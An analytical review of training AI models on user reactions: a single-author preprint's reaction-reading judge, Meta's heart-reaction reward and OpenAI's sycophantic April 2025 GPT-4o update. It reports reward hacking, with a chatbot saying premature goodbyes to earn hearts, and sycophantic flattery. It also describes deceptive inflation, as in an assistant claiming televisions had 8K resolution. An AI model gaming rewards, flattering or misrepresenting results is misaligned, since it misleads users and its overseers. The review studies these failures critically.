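Kongsilp then built a separate judge, a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B trained to read users' reactions. It receives the request, the user's words and the kind of move the user made next, such as replying, repeating the request or leaving. Its input doesn't include what the agent did. Its weights are frozen during a run, so the agent's training can't change how it judges.

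This design avoids an LLM judge's preference for long or well-formatted responses. It also removes the evidence needed to recognise some sarcasm, such as a user's thanks for another walnut cake.

The reader gives one of five answers:

- 100, exactly right
- 80, acceptable
- 20, one part was wrong
- 0, wrong
- null, unclear

An attempt that gets either of the first two scores becomes a lesson, and a score of 20 or 0 triggers a retry. If the score is null, the reader abstains and the agent learns nothing from the attempt. The reader also abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. There is no middle score, so a lukewarm reaction can't count as weak approval by default.

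Kongsilp built three versions and trained the first on the satisfaction labels used for WildReward, plus silent and noncommittal replies marked null. On held-out reactions, version 1 had a false-accept rate of only 2.9%. But it gave full marks, with a confidence above 0.9, when a user politely gave up, because its training data contained few such cases.

For version 2, the larger model Qwen3-32B labelled about 111,000 reactions from six public datasets. It also wrote and labelled 4,728 difficult reactions, including sarcastic, vague and politely unhappy ones. The small reader learned to reproduce the larger model's probabilities for the five answers. Kongsilp set the confidence threshold to keep false accepts at or below 3%.

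That limit was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. When Kongsilp retrained version 2 without examples of booking and ordering, the task type closest to shopping, the model accepted 8.1% of the negative reactions to booking and ordering tasks. Version 3 used the same small model and inputs but changed the question, as described below.

### The labeller misread its own sarcasm

Another weakness of the 3% limit is that it counts errors against Qwen3-32B's labels, which can themselves be wrong. Changing the threshold can't fix this. Under version 3's labelling guide, Qwen3-32B misclassified as approval about half of the politely unhappy reactions it had written, about half of the sarcastic ones, a quarter of those in which the user reluctantly settled, and 16% of those offering warm thanks for trying.

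Some of these reactions may have been badly written rather than misread, since a model told to write a sarcastic message can produce one that sounds sincere. Kongsilp does not report having people check them. Either way, the reader received many training labels that contradicted the text's intended meaning.

Kongsilp takes this as evidence that using a larger model to label the reactions won't be enough to fix the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because Qwen3-32B is much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and none of those models labelled the same reactions.

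### Asking whether there is a verdict at all

Version 2 only scores the reaction, so a user who politely gives up can be counted as approving. Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if so. This check is meant to exclude thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, settling for the result, silence, and moving on without comment.

Write $c$ for the reader's probability that the reaction is a clear verdict, $\hat s$ for its most likely score and $p(\hat s)$ for its confidence in that score. The weight $w$ of an attempt in training is then:

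$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge 0.80,\ p(\hat s)\ge 0.70 \text{ and } \hat s = 100\\ 0.5 & \text{if } c \ge 0.80,\ p(\hat s)\ge 0.70 \text{ and } \hat s = 80\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The table shows how the versions treat some common reactions. The entries for version 1 are its actual answers, while those for versions 2 and 3 mostly come from their labelling guides.

| Reaction | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
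|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "Ok, that works" | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| "I guess that'll do" | 100 | null | null |
| "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" | 100 | often approval | null |
| "I said size 9" | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Kongsilp then gave versions 2 and 3 the same 2,622 reactions recorded in earlier runs. Version 2 classified 93 (15.8%) of the 589 give-ups and polite complaints as successes, while version 3 misclassified only 6 (1.0%). But version 3 also missed more real approval. It recognised 59% of plain acceptances, such as a short "ok, thanks", compared with 70% for version 2.

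The drop to 1.0% probably overstates how well version 3 would do with new users. Kongsilp designed it after seeing version 2 fail. The test reactions came from those failed runs, and version 3's labelling guide contains an example almost identical to a give-up from them. The two-question design is sensible, but this test can't separate its effect from that of training on very similar cases.

### What one bad night did to the agent

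The first experiment with a reader used version 1 and a simulated user with one fixed sentence per outcome. Four of the five runs reached 34 to 59 by day 14. The fifth never received a lesson and was at 6.

For the next experiment, Kongsilp made the simulated user more realistic. A program picks the user's behaviour at random, with odds that depend on the outcome and on which of six personalities the user has, and Gemini 3 Flash writes the message. Before the adjustment for personality, a user whose agent bought nothing gives up 50% of the time, repeats the request 30% of the time and says nothing 20% of the time. Even after an exact match, the user praises or accepts the purchase only 60% of the time.

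With this user and version 2 of the reader, two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 reached by the runs trained on true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first morning after training and never recovered.

In one of these three, a user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under 60 dollars, and the agent bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and said they would leave it for now. Version 2 scored this as 100, with a confidence of 0.92, so that night the agent trained to imitate the failed attempt. Users had the same kind of reaction to all five failures that the three runs learned from on their first night.

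So few examples could do this much damage partly because the model had little else to learn from. The 20 runs that used any version of the reader each had at most six lessons on the first night. In the collapsed runs, each step of a lesson also counted as a separate training example. A successful purchase takes three or four steps, while an untrained agent that fails usually continues to the limit of 15, so one accepted failure could outweigh several successes.

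The damage then sustained itself, because an agent that buys nothing produces only failures, so any further lessons also come from misread reactions. In the three collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of all lessons were failures. When Kongsilp gave every lesson equal weight and waited for five new lessons before training, two of five runs still collapsed.

The best evidence that the bad lessons caused the collapse comes from the first night, when all runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only the one that had no lessons ended below 28. Since chance largely determined which runs had a misread give-up on day one, this is close to a controlled comparison. A better test would be to repeat a collapsed run with only the bad lessons removed.

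Kongsilp also reports a strong negative correlation across 97 two-week runs between the share of failures among the lessons and the final exam score (Spearman's $\rho = -0.81$, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings). Among the 72 runs not judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is weaker evidence because it is partly circular. A collapsed agent can only produce failures, so a low score also raises the share of failed lessons.

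### Clean lessons and a slow decline

With version 3 and the same realistic user, four of five runs were at 53 to 60 on day 14, compared with 62 to 63 for training on true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. A 1% error rate on polite reactions could therefore still ruin a run if the error came early.

Kongsilp extended the runs to 60 days. The four good runs fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, which was no better than self-judgement. The runs trained on true outcomes stayed at about 62.

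Misread reactions don't obviously explain this decline, since only 2% to 10% of the lessons in these four runs came from failures. But the reader accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the agent trained on true outcomes, and the agent learned from only 10% to 13% of its own successes.

Repetition is one possible explanation. The system trains each night on a store that holds about 40 to 50 recent lessons. At 20 lessons a day, a lesson leaves the store after two or three nights, but at two a day it stays for three weeks or more. The agent may therefore have overfitted to a few old purchases. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If runs with that limit also faded, scarcity would be the likely cause.

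Abstaining on unclear reactions therefore has a drawback that doesn't show up in a two-week test. A developer who follows this advice needs another source of correct examples, or a rule for training less often when there are few new ones.

### Customers who thank the agent for a failure

The WebShop user always knows whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Success depends mainly on the final state of the database, but the customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

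Before any training, version 3 classified the endings of 292 conversations. It labelled 34 as showing approval, but the agent had failed in 20 of those conversations. The customers had thanked the agent clearly and sincerely, often after it had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail.

On airline tasks, the reader found approval after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes, probably because some of these tasks correctly end in refusing the request, and users rarely express approval when refused. On retail tasks, approval was a much better sign of success, appearing after 50% of successes and 6% of failures.

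Kongsilp then trained agents of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for 30 days, with three runs per condition. The agents practised only airline and retail tasks. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed on day 0 and day 30.

| Agent and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) | Lessons that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 100% |
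| 1.7B, version 3 | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 100% |
| 0.6B, version 3 | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 20% |

In 80% of the lessons the reader accepted, the agent had failed the task. In one of these, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer said everything was perfect, and the reader scored the reaction 100 with a confidence of 0.99.

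The clearest damage was to the larger agent's airline score, which fell almost to zero with the reader but rose with true outcomes. Telecom scores also fell with correct lessons, so those falls can't be attributed to the reader. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, so the training may have narrowed the agent's skills. Over all tasks, the 1.7B agents ended at 4% with the reader and 13% with true outcomes, a difference that isn't statistically significant with three runs each.

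The smaller agent's scores on the tasks it practised didn't change. Kongsilp attributes this to how little it learned from about two conversations a day.

### Misread users and uninformed users

The cases of the loafers and the cancelled flights look alike in a training log, but they need different remedies. In both, the attempt failed but received warm thanks and a high score.

| | Loafers | Flights |
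|---|---|---|
| What the user knew | The agent had bought nothing | Only what the agent had said |
| What the thanks were for | The effort | The result |
| What the reader concluded | Approval of the result (wrong) | Approval of the result (correct) |
| What could prevent the false accept | Abstaining when there is no clear verdict | Checking the database |

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the second problem mathematically. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the user, and $O(s)$ the part that the user saw. The user forms a belief $B$ about what happened from $O(s)$ alone. Training on the user's feedback then maximises:

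$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ stands for the possible events that fit what the user saw. Suppose a customer reads "Your flights are cancelled" and thinks the message is 90% likely to be true. If a real cancellation is worth 1 and a false claim 0, then $G_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.9 whether or not the agent cancelled the flights, so the feedback gives the agent no reason to cancel them.

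Lang and colleagues prove that if what the user sees depends only on what happened, a policy that is optimal for the user's feedback but not for the user's real interests must make its work look better than it is, give up some real value to make a good impression, or both. They call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In one of their examples, an assistant hides the error message from a failed software installation.

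This happened during training in a simulated shopping experiment. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant on ratings that a larger language model gave at the end of each conversation. The ratings rose during training, while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did.

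Their remedy is to delay the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchased television has the right resolution. With this change, both the ratings and the value of the purchases rose. An online study with real participants also found that this assistant served them better.

Kongsilp suggests a similar source of evidence from real use. A returned product or a cancelled booking can reveal a failure that the user didn't notice at first, and people don't take such actions to be polite. This evidence can be slow to appear, since a customer may not discover for weeks that a refund never arrived. Until then, a developer can check the database where possible and ignore thanks for results that the customer couldn't verify.

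### Would real users behave this way?

Every user in Kongsilp's experiments is simulated. The WebShop user's habits, including how often it gives up after a failure, are Kongsilp's own estimates, so the collapse rate of three in five can't be applied directly to a real product.

There is some evidence that real people can approve of many customer-service conversations that a benchmark counts as failures. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. These people judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations to be successful. This disagreement also raises doubts about the benchmark. Audits have found errors in τ-bench's tasks and rewards, and if τ²-bench has similar errors, some of the failed conversations that Kongsilp's customers praised may have been handled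 well.

Simulated customers may also thank the agent too readily. In the same study, GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns as a customer. People did so in 15.3% of theirs, and were more likely to reply with something like "Wrong reservation". *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in sales chats that had verified payment records. Among people who didn't buy, 25.1% of the sampled replies expressed resistance, compared with only 13.5% of the simulated replies. Real customers who lost interest tended to stall and then stop replying.

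If this holds for assistants, real users would produce fewer polite give-ups than assumed in Kongsilp's experiments, and therefore fewer false accepts. They would also stay silent more often, making lessons even scarcer, and a scarcity of lessons accompanied the 60-day decline.

The gap between simulated and real users also varies between groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared how often an agent succeeded with simulated customers and with real ones on τ-bench retail tasks. The success rates differed by 11.7 percentage points on average for speakers of White Mainstream English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Language (AAL). Kongsilp doesn't report how accurately the reader interprets AAL.

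The agents' small size also limits these findings. Models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters start with few skills and may be unusually easy to ruin with one night's training. A single misread message would have less effect on a larger model that trains on thousands of conversations at a time, although the model would still learn from frequent misreadings. The comparisons with true outcomes aren't perfectly controlled either, because on WebShop only the other judges gave the agent retries and preference pairs.

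The study is a preprint by one author, dated November 2026. Decentralized Science, Inc., with which Kongsilp is affiliated, funded it and owns the intellectual property. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check the statistics or repeat the runs with a user they design themselves.

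## Heart reactions as a reward at Meta

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot to earn heart reactions, then tested it on real users. The version trained most strongly for hearts drew 28% more of them than a version trained without the heart reward, but it also began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished talking.

### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal for the Meta AI chatbot that was common enough to train on, linked to long-term satisfaction, and easy to interpret as positive or negative. Only about 0.1% of responses get a heart, but that is still a lot of data on a service of Meta's size.

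To check whether reactions were linked to satisfaction, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. After controlling for first-day usage, a 10-percentage-point increase in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

This is a correlation, and cheerful people may both click more hearts and come back more often. The effect is also small at realistic rates of heart reactions. If the share counts hearts per response, a 10-point increase means a person puts a heart on one more response in every ten. The largest gain in the live test was from 0.1% to 0.128%, which would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02% even if hearts caused people to stay.

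### What a missing heart means

The training set had a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Hearts are so rare in the raw data that a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting 0, so Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label.

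Raising the share of hearts changes the scale of the scores but not their order. It multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a response with a real 0.1% chance of a heart should score 0.10, and one with a 0.2% chance should score about 0.18.

Responses labelled 0 because they got no heart are a bigger problem. If users like half of all responses, at most one liked response in 500 gets a heart, so the false-reject rate is at least 99.8%. The training set would then contain about 450,000 liked responses labelled 0, compared with 100,000 hearts.

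These false rejects would do little harm if pleased users clicked at random. Leaving aside accidental and malicious clicks, the chance of a heart is:

$$P(\text{heart}\mid x,y) = P(\text{pleased}\mid x,y)\times P(\text{heart}\mid \text{pleased},x,y)$$

Hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The reward model may therefore not rank responses by how many users they please, as it would if pleased users were equally likely to click the heart on every response. Suppose a correct answer about taxes pleases 90% of users, of whom 0.05% click, and a warm goodbye pleases 70%, of whom 0.5% click. The goodbye pleases fewer people, but its heart rate is nearly 8 times as high (0.35% against 0.045%).

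Peng and colleagues took WildReward's negative labels from users' complaints. A heart has no negative counterpart, so a developer who uses only hearts needs another source of negative labels.

Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single responses can teach a model to compare responses. They took a public set of preference pairs, kept one response from each pair, and trained a reward model on those single responses. Its accuracy was only 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs. However, every response labelled 0 in this test was one that an annotator had rejected, so the test doesn't cover cases where a 0 means only that the user didn't react.

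### How well the score predicted hearts

On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen response with a heart above a randomly chosen one without a heart 85% of the time. The model's input also includes the conversation, so it could have reached this AUROC by recognising grateful users, without judging the responses.

In a second test, Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of heart reactions it had produced in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but a standard 95% confidence interval would still run from about 0.80 to 0.99.

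This makes the score useful for blocking a release that would get fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it mostly measures positive tone. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation is weaker evidence about what happens when training pushes a policy toward high scores.

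### The live test

The three versions in the live test differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Training also used a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The policy generated four responses to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest reward. A KL penalty limited drift.

Han and colleagues then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the live results with scores on fixed sets of prompts.

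| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is clearly above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 37%. The moderate version's interval runs from 1% to 19%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the correct intervals are probably wider.

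The reward model slightly overestimated both gains. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because a score from a Bradley-Terry model has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. The helpfulness model predicts that a response with the baseline version's average score would win about 56% of comparisons against one with the aggressive version's average score, and about 52% against one with the moderate version's.

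Unsafe responses rose by more than a point in both versions. Tripling the weight of the heart reward didn't raise them further, so some of the change may be variation between training runs. The paper's claim that the method maintains helpfulness and safety is reasonable for the moderate version but too strong for the aggressive one.

### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

The clearest error is easy to trace from users' habits to the trained model:

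1. Users often gave a heart as a friendly way to close a conversation.
2. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart.
3. The reward model learned this pattern, and many of its highest-scoring responses were farewells.
4. When one of the policy's four responses was a farewell, it therefore had a better chance of winning, and training made farewells more likely.
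5. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one.

The reward model had learned a correlation between goodbyes and hearts that wasn't causal. A user who is about to leave tends to get a goodbye and to click a heart, but saying goodbye to someone who wants to keep talking doesn't make them happier.

In one example, the high-scoring response to a user's greeting is "Hello! It was nice chatting with you", followed by an invitation to get in touch again. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye each time. Han and colleagues found such repetition only in the aggressive version and reported no visible reward hacking in the moderate one. But the moderate version said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions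 as the baseline.

This evidence is stronger than in most of the cases so far, because the error is visible in the labels, the reward model's scores and the policy, and the behaviour increased with the weight of the reward. Retraining the reward model without the hearts that users gave at the end of a conversation could confirm the exact cause.

The additional messages with "bye" probably account for little of the 28% gain. If they also drew hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. The rest must come from other changes, such as a warmer tone or farewells that don't use the word "bye".

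Some of it could also come from Han and colleagues measuring hearts per message. If users give the same number of hearts per conversation, but the chatbot's farewells shorten the average conversation from five responses to four, the heart rate rises by 25% without anyone being more satisfied. Counting hearts per conversation or per user would rule this out.

### Refusals, facts and companionship

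People rarely put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the bias in and relied on the separate safety reward to offset it.

Relabelling a few hundred complaints about refusals largely fixed a similar bias in WildReward. With hearts, though, the only evidence against a refusal is that the user didn't click, and removing some of the examples labelled zero doesn't add any examples of good refusals with hearts.

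The reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and false responses. Users do give hearts to factual answers, but they decide based on whether they believe an answer rather than whether it is true. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward was probably useful only for tone and style.

Tone changed most. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length stayed within 2% of the baseline. A sentiment classifier also rated them more positive. The change wasn't always an improvement. When a user said that their day was going badly, the baseline's reply included the question "What's on your mind?" The reply from the version with the higher heart score had encouragement and a list of resources instead.

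The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already common. Those users may want a warmer tone, but like OpenAI's goblins, it can spread to other conversations, such as one with someone who asks about taxes and never clicks a heart.

### Is a heart unambiguous?

Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because they consider its sentiment unambiguous. A heart is indeed hard to mistake for anger, but it doesn't show what the feeling is about.

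Suppose an assistant spends an hour helping someone with a job application, then writes "Good luck! Bye!" The user puts a heart on that last message out of gratitude for the whole hour. The farewell gets the label 1, and the useful drafts before it get 0. Han and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that feedback at the end of a long conversation may be about earlier responses or the user's own prompts.

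Research on hearts that people send each other supports the distinction. Smith, Hillberg and Levonian (2023), in *Thoughts & Prayers*, surveyed 808 users of CaringBridge, a site where patients and their families post updates about an illness. Of the respondents who visit these pages, 79% agreed that a heart was a way of saying "I support you". Many also used it to show that they had read an update, whether the news was good or bad. A few took it to mean that someone loved the content, and avoided it on upsetting posts. CaringBridge's heart is also its logo, and people were responding to friends and relatives, so the percentages don't apply to a chatbot. But a system that treated these hearts as ratings of the content would often be wrong.

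Even the feeling an emoji expresses can be ambiguous, because people sometimes use emoji ironically. Minich, Kerr and Moreno (2025), in *Adolescent Emoji Use in Text-Based Messaging*, held focus groups with 31 adolescents, who described sarcastic uses more often than sincere ones. They used positive faces for "smiling through the pain" and the sunglasses face to mock people. They expected adults to read emoji literally and chose emoji accordingly when messaging them. It is unknown whether teenagers treat a chatbot more like a friend or an adult.

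Older and younger people can read the same emoji in opposite ways. Shi (2026), in *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm*, asked 29 people to rate emoji from 1 to 5 for joy, praise and sarcasm. The 21 participants aged 18 to 25 gave WeChat's "Smile" an average of 4.29 for sarcasm, and the eight over 40 gave it 1.25. The two groups split similarly on WeChat's "Bye" emoji. The sample is tiny, but *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic preference* reports a similar split on WeChat, where older people read one emoji as "goodbye" and younger people often read it as "speechless" or "end friendship".

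People may use the heart sarcastically less often than these faces. One of the adolescents described it as a sincere way to show feeling, and *Spice up Your Chat* (2017) found that neutral emoji suit irony best. Neither source tested heart reactions, and a sarcastic heart on a bad answer would still be a false accept.

Groups may also differ in how readily they click the heart. Butterworth, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Sender Gender Influences Emoji Interpretation in Text Messages*, asked participants to judge texts to a female coworker. The participants found messages with a heart or a kissing face more appropriate from a woman than from a man. If similar norms make men more reluctant to give a chatbot a heart, responses that men like will get lower scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, found that age, gender and culture all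 affected how 523 people in Britain and China classified face emoji. A developer could check for such effects by comparing how often different groups give hearts to responses that users separately rate as equally good.

### The case for hearts, and a proposed constraint

Han and colleagues make a reasonable case for the method. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their choices may not match what ordinary users value. Hearts come directly from users at almost no cost, and the live test confirmed that training on hearts increases how many users give. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that a heart is only a proxy for satisfaction. They found that the heart and helpfulness rewards mostly rose together, and that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the damage.

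This case is strongest for the modest use they settle on, in which hearts have a small weight alongside other rewards. It would be stronger still if they had asked users in the live test which version they preferred. The increase in hearts shows that the policy succeeded at earning hearts, but showing that users were better off would require a separate measure of satisfaction.

To control the goodbyes, they propose rewarding hearts only when a response is also helpful. One way to write this is:

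$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{heart}}(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad r_{\text{help}}(x,y)\ge\tau$$

Here $r_{\text{heart}}$ and $r_{\text{help}}$ are the two reward models' scores, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable helpfulness score. In the original training, each reward model had its own set of prompts, so a premature goodbye in response to one of the heart model's prompts was not scored for helpfulness. With the constraint, it would get no reward unless its helpfulness score was at least $\tau$, though a goodbye to someone who is leaving could still meet that threshold.

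Han and colleagues haven't tested this. It should work well on obviously unhelpful responses, such as a goodbye in reply to a greeting. It would help less with subtler changes, because the policy is still rewarded for choosing the response most likely to get a heart among those that pass the threshold. For example, a correct answer that ends with a blessing would score higher than the same answer with a useful follow-up question.

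### Later work on reactions

Another team at Meta reached a more negative conclusion. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried using models to predict user signals, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They judged these predictive models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because a policy could exploit the models' biases too easily.

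Several of those biases match what happened with hearts. Users tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. They often skipped a clarifying question and reacted to the final answer, so the reward model undervalued such questions. It also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. Because reactions are much more common in some uses than in others, the model could score well by recognising a use such as romantic role-play, without assessing the response.

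Nie and colleagues used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward instead. They dropped the heart model and kept two other user-signal models, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning. They were trying to increase engagement, so they didn't reject these rewards out of a general objection to pleasing users.

They also found that a habit can spread independently of the reward model. When they removed all emoji from the reward model's input, the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji per response over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns. Similar copying may help explain why the chatbot said goodbye at every turn, since once it had said "bye" in a conversation, it had its own example to imitate.

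*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) also learns from users, but predicts several behaviours over different periods instead of one positive reaction. A developer can then reward some behaviours and penalise others. If the predictions include whether the user sends another message, a premature goodbye should stand out, because it raises the predicted chance of a heart but lowers the predicted chance of a reply. The developer would still have to choose carefully which behaviours to reward and which to penalise, since a policy rewarded for every further message could learn to keep people talking when they want to leave.

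## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

Meta discovered the side effects of its heart reward in a test with three versions of one model, while OpenAI discovered a similar problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with the help of a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The updated model was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

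### The update and the rollback

The main sources are OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its fuller one of 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The release of the GPT‑4o update began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

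By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first.

In training, OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the thumbs reward. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple sum illustrates how this can happen:

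$$r = w_{\text{main}}\,r_{\text{main}} + w_{\text{thumbs}}\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose an honest correction scores 0.3 higher than a flattering answer on the main reward but 0.5 lower on the thumbs reward. If only the main reward counts, the correction scores 0.3 higher overall. If the main reward has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbs reward 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor its formula.

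OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a test that isolates the thumbs reward. Such a test would repeat the whole update without that reward, then without each of the other changes in turn. Memory is another possible cause. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* says memory made the effect stronger, but OpenAI said only that this happens in some cases and that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

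The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) quotes a version posted by a user called Pliny, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". The revised version told the model to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. OpenAI says changing the prompt quickly removed much of the harm, but this doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, because a new instruction can suppress a habit learned in training.

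### Why the A/B test missed the problem

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns of a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
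| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Interconnects, an AI newsletter, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. The testers' vague sense that something was off was easy to overrule when so many other results were good.

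An A/B test, like Meta's live test of hearts, compares users' reactions to different versions of a product. It can reveal whether a model that scores well with a reward model also pleases real users. It can't tell why they are pleased. Suppose positive feedback $m$ depends on how useful the responses are, $q$, and how agreeable they are, $a$:

$$m = q + \lambda a$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, an update that lowers usefulness by 2 points and raises agreeableness by 10 increases $m$ by 3. The thumbs reward trains the model to increase $m$, and the A/B test also measures $m$, so a larger test would only have measured the same error more precisely.

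Side-by-side choices and usage patterns are measured separately from thumbs ratings, but flattery can raise them too. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles rather than by whether it pleased them. A test of how often the model corrects a user's false belief would also have been independent of users' approval.

### Do people prefer agreement?

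OpenAI's explanation depends on users rewarding agreeable answers. The classic evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined what human feedback rewards, using 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of preference, though no single feature changed the probability that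 a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a correction without an explanation in 95% of cases. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

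These crowdworkers were judging other people's misconceptions. Someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT may be reacting to a correction of their own belief, and could resent it more than a crowdworker would.

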